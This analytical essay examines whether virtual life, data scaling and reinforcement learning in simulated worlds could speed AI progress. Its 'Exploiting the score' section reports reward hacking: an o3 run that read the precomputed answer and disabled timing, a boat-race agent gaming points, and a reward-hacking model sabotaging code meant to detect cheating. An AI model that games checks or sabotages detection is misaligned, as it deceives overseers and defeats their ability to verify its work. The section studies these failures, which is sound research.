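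Optimists expected the profit motive to drive investment, hardware to improve and many more people to find daily uses for immersive technology. The technology journalist Edward Baig asked how so much financial and intellectual investment could fail to produce something that profoundly affects everyday life. Reality Labs' losses since then are a strong counterexample, at least up to 2026.

Sceptics replied that immersive spaces already existed and attracted only niche audiences. They also thought most people would prefer to stay mainly in the real world even if headsets became cheap and comfortable. Sales so far fit this view, though people may dislike the present hardware rather than immersion itself. Some respondents on both sides expected digital additions to the real world to become more popular than full immersion, and the shift from headsets to glasses since 2022 is consistent with that.

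### What lasted after the pandemic

The pandemic was a natural experiment on premise 1. In 2020, governments closed offices, schools and meeting places, so people had to do online what they would otherwise have done in person. Once the restrictions ended, they could go back, so whatever they still did online was closer to a free choice.

Experts whom Pew and Elon consulted early in the pandemic mostly expected the change to last. According to Pew Research Center's *Experts Say the ‘New Normal’ in 2025 Will Be Far More Tech-Driven*, they predicted more work from home by 2025, more virtual social life and entertainment, and fewer outings in public than in 2020. Clifford Lynch, who directed the Coalition for Networked Information, more moderately predicted that the move to home working would not fully reverse but that offices would keep some role.

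Remote work has gone roughly as Lynch expected. In the United States and many other rich countries, it jumped in 2020 and fell back as offices reopened, but settled well above its 2019 level. It has a limit, because nurses, builders and cooks cannot do most of their work through a computer.

Immersive technology did not keep its gains. Henning Schulzrinne, a former chief technology officer of the US communications regulator, had suggested that both video conferencing and virtual reality would become more common among employees outside the technology sector. Video meetings did become routine, but Meta closed Horizon Workrooms, its virtual meeting space. Omdia's figures show headset shipments falling every year from 2022 to 2025. IDC reports a 10 percent rise in 2024, but neither firm's figures show a return to the peak. People who had good reason to try virtual reality in 2020 and 2021 evidently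 found a flat screen good enough for most purposes.

A pandemic could also speed up technology without moving people into virtual life. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev argue in *Does Covid-19 Accelerate the Cybernetic Revolution and Transition from E-Government to E-State?* that COVID-19 made a new wave of innovation more likely to begin in the 2030s. They expect medicine to bring the new technologies together and AI systems to take over some functions of government. Even if they are right about the timing, the acceleration they describe comes mostly from greater demand for medical and related technology, so it does little to support premise 1.

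### The limit of waking hours

Far more people use ordinary screens than have ever used immersive worlds. In September 2026, an average of 3.64 billion people a day, about 44 percent of the world's population, used at least one of Meta's apps, such as Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. But that number had grown only 3 percent in a year, compared with 8 percent the year before, when it reached 3.54 billion (Meta, 2025).

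Slower growth at one company does not prove that the whole internet is near its limit, since users may be going elsewhere. A count of daily users also does not measure time, because someone who sends one message counts as much as someone who scrolls for five hours. The number of advertisements Meta showed rose 10 percent over the same year, faster than the number of users, but the company may have shown more ads per hour while people spent no more time on its apps.

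AI chatbots have added a new kind of screen activity. They had no mass audience before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people now use them every week. A conversation with a chatbot needs no headset or avatar, but it is a virtual environment in the broad sense, because a person and a program both act in it and software can record what they do. Some chatbot use probably replaces web searches and other things people already did on a screen, so it can grow very quickly without adding much to total time online.

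That total cannot keep doubling. Someone who spends six hours a day online can double that once, to twelve hours, but a second doubling would take all 24. People can watch television and use a phone at once, so the limit is a little higher than 24 hours. The number of users can also grow, because a large minority of the world's population has no internet access. But even if everyone alive used Meta's apps every day, the company's audience would be only about 2.3 times its present size.

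Premise 1 is therefore sound in its broad form. A large share of life already takes place where software can record it, and the share is probably still rising, though more slowly among people who have long been online. The narrow form, a general move into immersive worlds, has little support beyond the growth of Roblox and similar games. People could spend far more of their waking hours in such worlds, so a cheap and comfortable device could still change the trend before 2050. Because much of the broad move has already happened, the hours people spend where software can record them can grow only a few times over. A further large increase in recordings would have to come mainly from capturing more of what people do in each hour.

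## Does recording more of human life speed up machine learning?

Training on more data improves language models, but each further gain takes several times as much data as the one before. Public text may also run short within a few years. So premise 3 of the argument from virtual life, that recordings speed up machine learning, depends on what developers could gain from recordings they do not yet have, such as private messages, speech and the steps people take in their work.

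### What ten times the data buys

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, a piece of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually follows.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

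loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can always know how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, a and b are constants the team estimated from its results.

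The team put b at about 0.28. Ten times as much data therefore divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. To divide it by 1.9 again, a developer needs a hundred times the original amount of data.

Later estimates of b are higher. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the team's results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got 0.366, which means that ten times the data cuts the data term by about 57 percent. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) got 0.353 for a different collection of text.

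The table applies the estimates of Besiroglu and colleagues to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team built to test its findings. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and in the other rows only the amount of data changes.

| Training data (tokens) | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 140 trillion | 0.014 | 1.913 |
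| 1,400 trillion | 0.006 | 1.905 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.899 |

The first tenfold increase in data lowers the total loss by about 2.2 percent, the next by about 1 percent and the third by less than half a percent. With the original constants, the first step would have lowered it by 3.6 percent. Extra data helps less under the new fit at this scale, despite the higher b, because the new fit also starts from a smaller data term.

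Small differences in loss can still accompany large differences in ability. Gopher, an earlier model, took as much compute to train as Chinchilla but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the newer formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 1.3 percent lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points more than Gopher.

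Gopher was too large for its data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. The split is best when increasing size by 1 percent would lower the loss as much as increasing data by 1 percent. In the formula, a × A/N^a then equals b × B/D^b. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, both are about 0.028. Since a and b are about equal, the best ratio hardly changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows.

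This weakens the argument from virtual life. To get the full benefit of ten times the data, a developer also needs a model ten times larger, and so a hundred times the compute. Extra recordings would be of limited use to a developer who could not afford the chips to train that larger model.

Developers often depart from the ratio deliberately. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training a smaller model on far more text can be worthwhile because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on more than 200 tokens per parameter. The formula is also less reliable for long-range forecasts. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it describes the original experiments well but predicts much larger training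 runs poorly, and its errors grow with the gap in compute.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much public text people have written and when developers would have used all of it. The pages in Google's index hold about 510 trillion tokens, though the figure could be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to be useful, but models can learn from good text more than once. Adjusting for both gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing as they had, developers would probably exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

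The research organisation Epoch AI lists the training set sizes of individual models up to August 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 4 models on 30 trillion. The list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this figure is probably a rough estimate, because it is more than six times the one for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

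Training sets for the most advanced language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. At that rate, a developer that started from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in mid-2027 and 1,000 trillion a little over a year later. Even a large error in the estimate of the stock would therefore move the date only slightly.

Errors about what counts as usable text have mattered more. In 2022 the same team predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It then learned that carefully filtered web pages can work better than hand-picked books and articles, which raised its estimate of good text fivefold. It also learned that training on the same text repeatedly does less harm than it had assumed. Several leading developers keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close those developers are to the limit.

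The estimates come close to testing premise 3 directly. People have already moved much of their social life online, and most of what they write there is private or hard for search engines to reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens of text, and that messaging apps hold about the same. If developers could use all of it, they would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half.

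Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, roughly as much text as Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, already holds. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Progress could continue after developers have used all the available text. With the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, they could still build larger models, and the gains could match those from up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. A lack of good text has already reduced what developers gain from larger training runs, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. But the analysis also says that new methods, especially reinforcement learning, kept progress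 from slowing in 2025.

### Repeated text and text from machines

The easiest way to get more out of a text collection is to train on it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating text and adding computer code could together make up for the loss of as much as three quarters of the text. Each further pass teaches the model less, so repetition can make a collection worth at most between 3 and 15 times its actual size, and reaching the upper figure would take a very wasteful number of passes. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for a factor of up to 5.

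Models can also write their own training text, which researchers call synthetic data. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Synthetic data have worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers. Developers can keep only the correct solutions, so the new data may be better than the model's average output. This kind of training can need little human data. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek needed only an estimated tens of millions of human-made tokens to generate trillions for its reasoning model R1.

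Without such checks, a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, can deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. The output becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation, because rare things tend to disappear. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a certain unusual expression. Even if a model had exactly that probability of using the expression in each text, there would be a 37 percent chance that it wrote 10,000 texts without using it. A successor trained only on those texts would have no examples of the expression to learn from, and neither would any later model in the chain.

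Varied data and a mixture of human and synthetic text both reduce model collapse. The human text can largely be old, so model collapse is mostly a reason to preserve existing recordings. New recordings are necessary for new words, events and skills.

### Recordings of what people do

Writers on the metaverse expect it to produce far more data than the web does. *The Metaverse Data Deluge* (Ooi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a world in which sensors and mobile devices constantly update a virtual copy of a shop, a city or a battlefield. *Open Metaverse* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) likewise predicts data "much larger and more varied than the traditional Internet". Both papers treat this chiefly as a problem of storing, combining and protecting data, which leaves open how much faster machines would learn from it.

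Behavioural recordings could be valuable even if they added little to the total amount of data. Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of skills and knowledge in it. The web contains many finished financial spreadsheets, for instance, but few records of how an analyst built one. A recording of the analyst's screen would fill that gap in coverage.

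Programming tools are already learning from their users. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Cursor's maker used these responses for reinforcement learning and reported in 2025 that its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes the tool more pleasant to use but doesn't make it much better at programming.

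Recorded gameplay has led to a clearer gain in ability. For its 2022 Video PreTraining project, OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software logged every key press and mouse movement. One model learned from these recordings to infer which keys a player was pressing from the video alone. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, and a second model learned to play by imitating them. After further training with rewards, the second model made a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long series of steps, in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games. A model trained with the same rewards but without learning from human play achieved almost nothing.

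This is good evidence that recordings of people acting in a virtual world can speed up learning there. But the carefully logged part amounted to about one person's working year, and the videos already existed, so although the project needed Minecraft players, it did not need more people to take up the game.

Life outside a computer is harder to record in a useful form. A camera on someone's head shows what their hands do but not the forces they apply, and a robot's hands are different from a person's. Researchers have therefore used first-person video mainly to teach robots to see. The 2022 project R3M trained a vision system on Ego4D, over 3,000 hours of everyday activity filmed by people wearing cameras. Robot controllers that used this system still needed demonstrations of each task, but they succeeded over 20 percent more often at simulated handling tasks than controllers that learned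 to see from scratch.

For office work, the evidence is mostly plans and purchases. Under Project Mercury, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Forethought imagines a much larger scheme, in which 1,000 people in every occupation record their screens and wear head cameras, producing about 300 years of experience of each job within four months. Forethought assumes a future learning method that needs as few examples as a person does. No experiment has measured how much today's methods would gain from recordings on this scale.

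Recordings of AI researchers would matter most for a singularity. AI can learn from plenty of computer code, but little data shows how a good researcher chooses which experiment to run. Forethought suggests that developers may have to record researchers' screens to teach AI this skill. There are only thousands of these researchers, and many work for the companies that want the data, so this would not require other people to live more of their lives virtually.

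### Consent and ownership

The largest unused collections are also the hardest to obtain lawfully. Training on private messages would be "a grave violation" of users' privacy, in the words of Villalobos and colleagues, and would probably be challenged in court. The messages also belong to several rival companies, so one developer probably couldn't use them all.

Immersive worlds raise further problems because headsets can track the eyes, face and hands. Chen and colleagues warn that criminals could use facial data from wearable devices to work out passwords. European data protection law requires a legal basis, such as consent, for any use of personal data and sets stricter conditions for biometric data that identify a person. Some American states, including California, also require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it.

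Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, since a firm's records of how it works may give it an advantage, and an AI trained on them could help its competitors. AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects this resistance to weaken as AI becomes more valuable. Developers could offer a firm more than its expected future profits, or train a separate model that only that firm may use. Either arrangement could fail if the firm distrusted the developer or if the firm's employees refused to help train their replacements. Separate models would also learn more slowly than one trained on data from every firm.

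These obstacles limit mass recording much more than they limit small, paid projects with willing participants. A few thousand hours of well-chosen recordings can fill a gap in coverage, so the law may restrict the quantity of human data without doing much to stop developers from getting the most useful kinds.

### If machines heard every word

Speech gives an idea of the upper limit. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues estimated from recordings of students that people speak about 16,000 words a day. A larger follow-up in 2025 found an average nearer 13,000. For a world population of 8.2 billion, the older figure gives about 130 trillion words a day and the newer one about 107 trillion. Both totals are probably too high, since the population includes babies.

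Even the lower total is equivalent to about 133 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times Qwen3's entire training set. A year of recording would produce about 49,000 trillion tokens, roughly 160 times the effective stock of public text.

Under the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, 160 times as much data would cut the part of a model's loss that comes from limited data by 84 percent. But for a model already trained on 300 trillion tokens, that part would be only about 0.011, so the cut would lower the total loss by roughly half a percent. Keeping the best ratio of data to model size would also require a model 160 times larger and over 25,000 times the compute. These figures show only the rough scale of the gain, because they apply the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it.

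The real gain from speech would probably be smaller, because the formula assumes that new data are as varied and informative as the old, and most conversation is repetitive. Once a model has been trained on a few million coffee orders, the next billion will improve it very little. Written text has the same problem to a lesser degree. Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers need only 10 to 40 percent of web text, even after removing duplicates. They also cite an experiment in which the best results came from a tenth of the original collection, and repeating that tenth worked at least as well as adding the rest.

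Some recordings would be much more useful than average. Many languages have millions of speakers but little written text, and skilled workers teach apprentices things that nobody has written down. A developer could record these speakers and workers without recording everyone else.

### A higher level at the old rate

Suppose that training data grow 2.7-fold a year and that developers suddenly obtain ten times as much. With b at 0.366, the usual growth cuts the data term by about 30 percent a year, while the sudden increase cuts it by 57 percent at once, equivalent to about two years and four months of usual growth. If the data then keep growing 2.7-fold a year, the data term keeps falling by 30 percent a year, so the jump raises performance without changing its rate of improvement.

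Once machines recorded nearly everything, the old rate of data growth would be hard to keep up, because people have a fixed number of waking hours and each year would add about the same amount. In the second year of total recording, the collection would double and the data term would fall by 22 percent. In the fifth year, the collection would grow by 25 percent and the term would fall by 8 percent. In the tenth, the collection would grow by 11 percent and the term would fall by 4 percent. The gains from data would therefore slow after recording became complete, unless people made better use of the data they had.

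Recordings alone therefore cannot meet the pace test. They could help indirectly if they made a model good enough to take over AI research, because it might then find better algorithms, including ones that learn more from each example.

The distinction between level and rate also weakens an objection to a singularity. Developers now improve their data partly by paying experts for better examples, which will stop working once machines are better than the experts. Forethought accepts that progress would then be slower, because machines would have to produce the better examples themselves. But if each step would otherwise have been shorter than the last, the steps would still get shorter even if every one took 50 percent longer. This reply works only if that percentage stays about the same. If better examples became harder to produce at every step, the percentage would grow and could cancel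 the acceleration.

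## Can machines learn in virtual worlds without us?

Machines can learn a great deal in virtual worlds that contain no people, at least where a program can check whether they have succeeded. They can practise at any hour, and a developer with enough compute can run thousands of copies of a simulated training environment, a virtual environment built for AI systems to practise in. Premise 3 of the argument from virtual life could therefore hold even if people stopped moving online.

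### Practice with an automatic check

Suppose a program that counts working days gives wrong answers for periods that include 29 February. A language model can learn from repairing it by reinforcement learning:

1. The environment opens a fresh copy of the program and gives the model a description of the fault.
2. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the program. It receives the result as text and chooses its next action.
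3. When the model stops, the environment runs tests that the model has not seen, for instance twenty pairs of dates with known answers. The reward is 1 if all twenty answers are right and 0 otherwise.
4. The model makes several more attempts from the same starting point. They differ because it picks its words partly at random.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely.

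One common algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The algorithm shifts the parameters in proportion to these numbers, often after dividing them by the spread of the rewards. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

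The model must therefore succeed occasionally before practice can help. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, a group of eight attempts has a 57 percent chance of including at least one success. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance, the group's chance falls to 0.08 percent. A network with random parameters would type nonsense and almost never repair the program. Language models start with a reasonable chance because they have already learned from code and text that people wrote.

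Practice can improve a model a lot from that starting point. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. During this phase of training, the model had no human solutions to imitate, and its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to over 70 percent.

Researchers disagree about how much of such a gain is new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. Training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Researchers at Nvidia later reported that longer training on more varied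 tasks did produce solutions the original model never found. Greater reliability is valuable either way, because a long task may require hundreds of correct steps in a row.

### From board games to office software

The clearest example of learning without human data is AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and a network with random parameters. The network estimated which moves were promising and which side was likely to win, and a search procedure used these estimates to look ahead. AlphaZero played against itself and adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the final result. Because its opponent was a copy of itself, the opponent improved at the same rate.

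AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, with about 5,000 specialised chips generating its training games. It learned from no human games. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. But chess can be simulated perfectly and its results are indisputable, and the team had to train a separate network for each kind of game.

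Developers now build environments that imitate office work. An early example was *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024), a test of 369 tasks on a real operating system with ordinary software such as spreadsheets and browsers. A script checks the computer's final state for each task, such as whether the right spreadsheet cells contain the right values. People completed about 72 percent of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12 percent. By early 2026, the strongest models roughly matched the human score. Companies build training environments in the same way, and The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year.

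Models can also help build the environments. DeepSeek used an automated process to create more than 1,800 environments for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, with tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip under many restrictions. Practice in these artificial environments improved the model's scores on separate tests of using software tools, whereas practice limited to coding and web search did not. So skills learned on invented tasks can carry over to others, but the variety of the practice matters.

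### Generated worlds

Building 3D worlds by hand is slow, so several groups train models to generate them. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user or an AI agent can explore. It generates 24 images a second, taking each movement into account in the next image. The scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind acknowledged that Genie 3 allowed only a limited range of actions and had difficulty with several independent characters in one scene.

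SIMA 2, an agent DeepMind announced in November 2025, can practise in such scenes. It sees only the picture on the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its predecessor completed 31 percent of a set of game tasks, compared with about 71 percent for people, and DeepMind says SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's rate. SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of human players. A version of DeepMind's Gemini model then proposed tasks and scored the agent's attempts, and the agent improved in unfamiliar games without further human examples.

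Generated worlds contain errors, and an agent can learn to depend on those errors. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of a video game. The agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,090 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random survived. When the researchers made the imitation less predictable, the trick stopped working and the agent survived for about 1,090 steps in the real game.

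Most generated worlds also depend on human recordings, because their makers train them on video. Dreamer, an agent that Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, instead builds a model of its surroundings from its own play and practises inside that model. It learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human gameplay to copy, although its controls were simpler than those of OpenAI's earlier Minecraft player, which needed human recordings.

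### From simulation to physical robots

In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. No simulator reproduces friction and weight exactly, so the team varied them at random and widened the range as the hand improved. A controller that worked across all the variations had a good chance of working on a real hand. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the controller completed 60 percent of cubes that needed 15 turns on the physical hand, but only 20 percent of the hardest ones.

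A racing drone called Swift did better in 2023. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained it in simulation, then used data from real flights to correct the simulator. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The researchers had not trained it to recover from a crash, however, and a change in lighting could disrupt its vision.

General-purpose models have begun to control robots too. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, claims that its Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, can do this even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model scored 64.9 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 27.6 percent. An Anthropic video shows physical robots unscrewing a bottle cap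 and solving a puzzle cube, though a video cannot show how often they fail. If the claim is right, abilities learned elsewhere can carry over to robots, which would then need less practice for each new task.

### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think an AI's own experience will replace human data as the main source of progress. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can reproduce much of what people can do but cannot by itself discover what nobody knows. Good human text is also running short. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because a better agent reaches new situations and so produces new training data.

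Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, with a program checking each one. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton do not think closed simulations are enough. In their account, AlphaZero belongs to an earlier "era of simulation", whose methods never extended to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined goals. They want agents that act in the real world for months or years and learn from measurable consequences. A health assistant might learn from a person's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Unlike virtual life, this approach requires agents to observe what happens to people, even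 if the agents never imitate them.

Relying on real-world feedback also slows learning down. An AI tutor with ten million pupils would receive ten million exam results, but would still have to wait a year to find out whether a year's teaching had worked. Silver and Sutton themselves note that the time needed to act in the physical world limits how fast agents can improve there, and they see this as a possible safety benefit.

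Rewards are another difficulty. A program can check a proof, but no program can determine for certain whether a business strategy was wise. Developers can train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), optimising harder for the predicted rating at first improved a separate measure that stood in for people's true preferences, then made it worse. Silver and Sutton propose that users' feedback should continually adjust which measurements count as rewards, so that a little human input could guide a lot of independent learning. That could correct mistakes users notice, but it would do less about harm that appears years later.

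### Exploiting the score

Even an automatic check can reward the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20 percent more than human players.

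Language models do similar things in software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model tried to exploit the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing mechanism.

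During training, a successful exploit earns a reward and becomes more likely, so the model gets better at cheating and may learn little about the task. Learning to cheat can also lead to other misbehavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat in coding environments. When the researchers later asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

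Developers can fix the flaws they find in an environment, and hidden tests make some exploits harder. But a more capable model may find flaws that its developers miss. The amount of useful practice therefore depends on compute and on how quickly people, or models they trust, can inspect and repair the environments.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test in unfamiliar games

A system that learns only in the environments its developers provide will need new ones for every new skill. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether models can do better. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player has to find out what its actions do and what counts as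 winning.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. The foundation set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for two leading models of spring 2026. Scores then rose steeply, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. But scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

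| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March (rescored in April) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on a small technology site. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72 percent for Fable 5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2 but does not state the harness, so neither score is directly comparable to the 62.7 percent.

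On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It loses the rest of its reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for both features.

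Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, including one by TNW, which later published *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better memory. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 percent on the Standard harness and 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, so the harness alone made a difference of more than 60 points. In a like-for-like comparison, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent.

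The Provider Adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, since human players remember what they were thinking on the previous move. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. However, ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games on the Standard harness.

Software around a model can raise scores in other ways too. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against earlier moves and use it to plan. They reported a score of about 99 percent with models that predate Astra. But nobody has verified the result, and they reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better score. They also used only the public games, and one entrant in an ARC Prize contest found that scores on public games were a poor guide to scores on the hidden ones.

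The improvement may also be narrower than it looks. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. There is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on earlier versions of the test, similarly concluded that models reasoned well mainly on subjects their knowledge already covered.

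Even so, a rise from 0.5 to 81 percent in eight months is strong evidence that models can now work out the rules of many small worlds without instruction. They do this by keeping track of what they have tried, without changing their parameters. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which research and business lack. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a successor for early 2027 that will test whether models can create new ideas.

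### What people still supply

Learning in virtual worlds still relies on people. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, and language models get that ability from text people wrote. Most generated worlds are based on people's videos, and engineers design environments and fix faulty checks. But the text and videos already exist, and the engineers are a small group of paid specialists, so none of this requires people to spend a growing share of their lives in virtual environments.

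Work that involves dealing with people is the main exception. Some environments for training customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. An agent can practise with it all night, but may learn to please the simulated customer and then annoy real ones, just as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned to disarm simulated monsters. Real conversations would correct this, and they become easier to obtain as more of them take place online. AI could therefore improve faster at selling, teaching and managing if people spent more of their lives online.

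Programming and mathematics depend on it much less, and they matter more for an intelligence explosion. The argument can therefore start from machines that practise on their own, without premise 1. AI research falls between the two kinds of work, because a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss but cannot easily score the choice of which method to try.

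## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

Models at the AI company Anthropic have improved roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is the best available estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development, but it covers only one company and has a wide margin of error. Premise 4 of the argument from virtual life requires more than a speedup, because machines must take over machine-learning research. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still choose what to study and which results to trust.

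Most published figures measure what AI models can do or how much code companies produce, rather than how much faster AI development has become. A model may be able to finish a task that takes a person all day, and a company may produce eight times as much code as it used to. The company's next model could still take as long to develop as the last one, because programming is only part of the work and more code does not always mean more progress.

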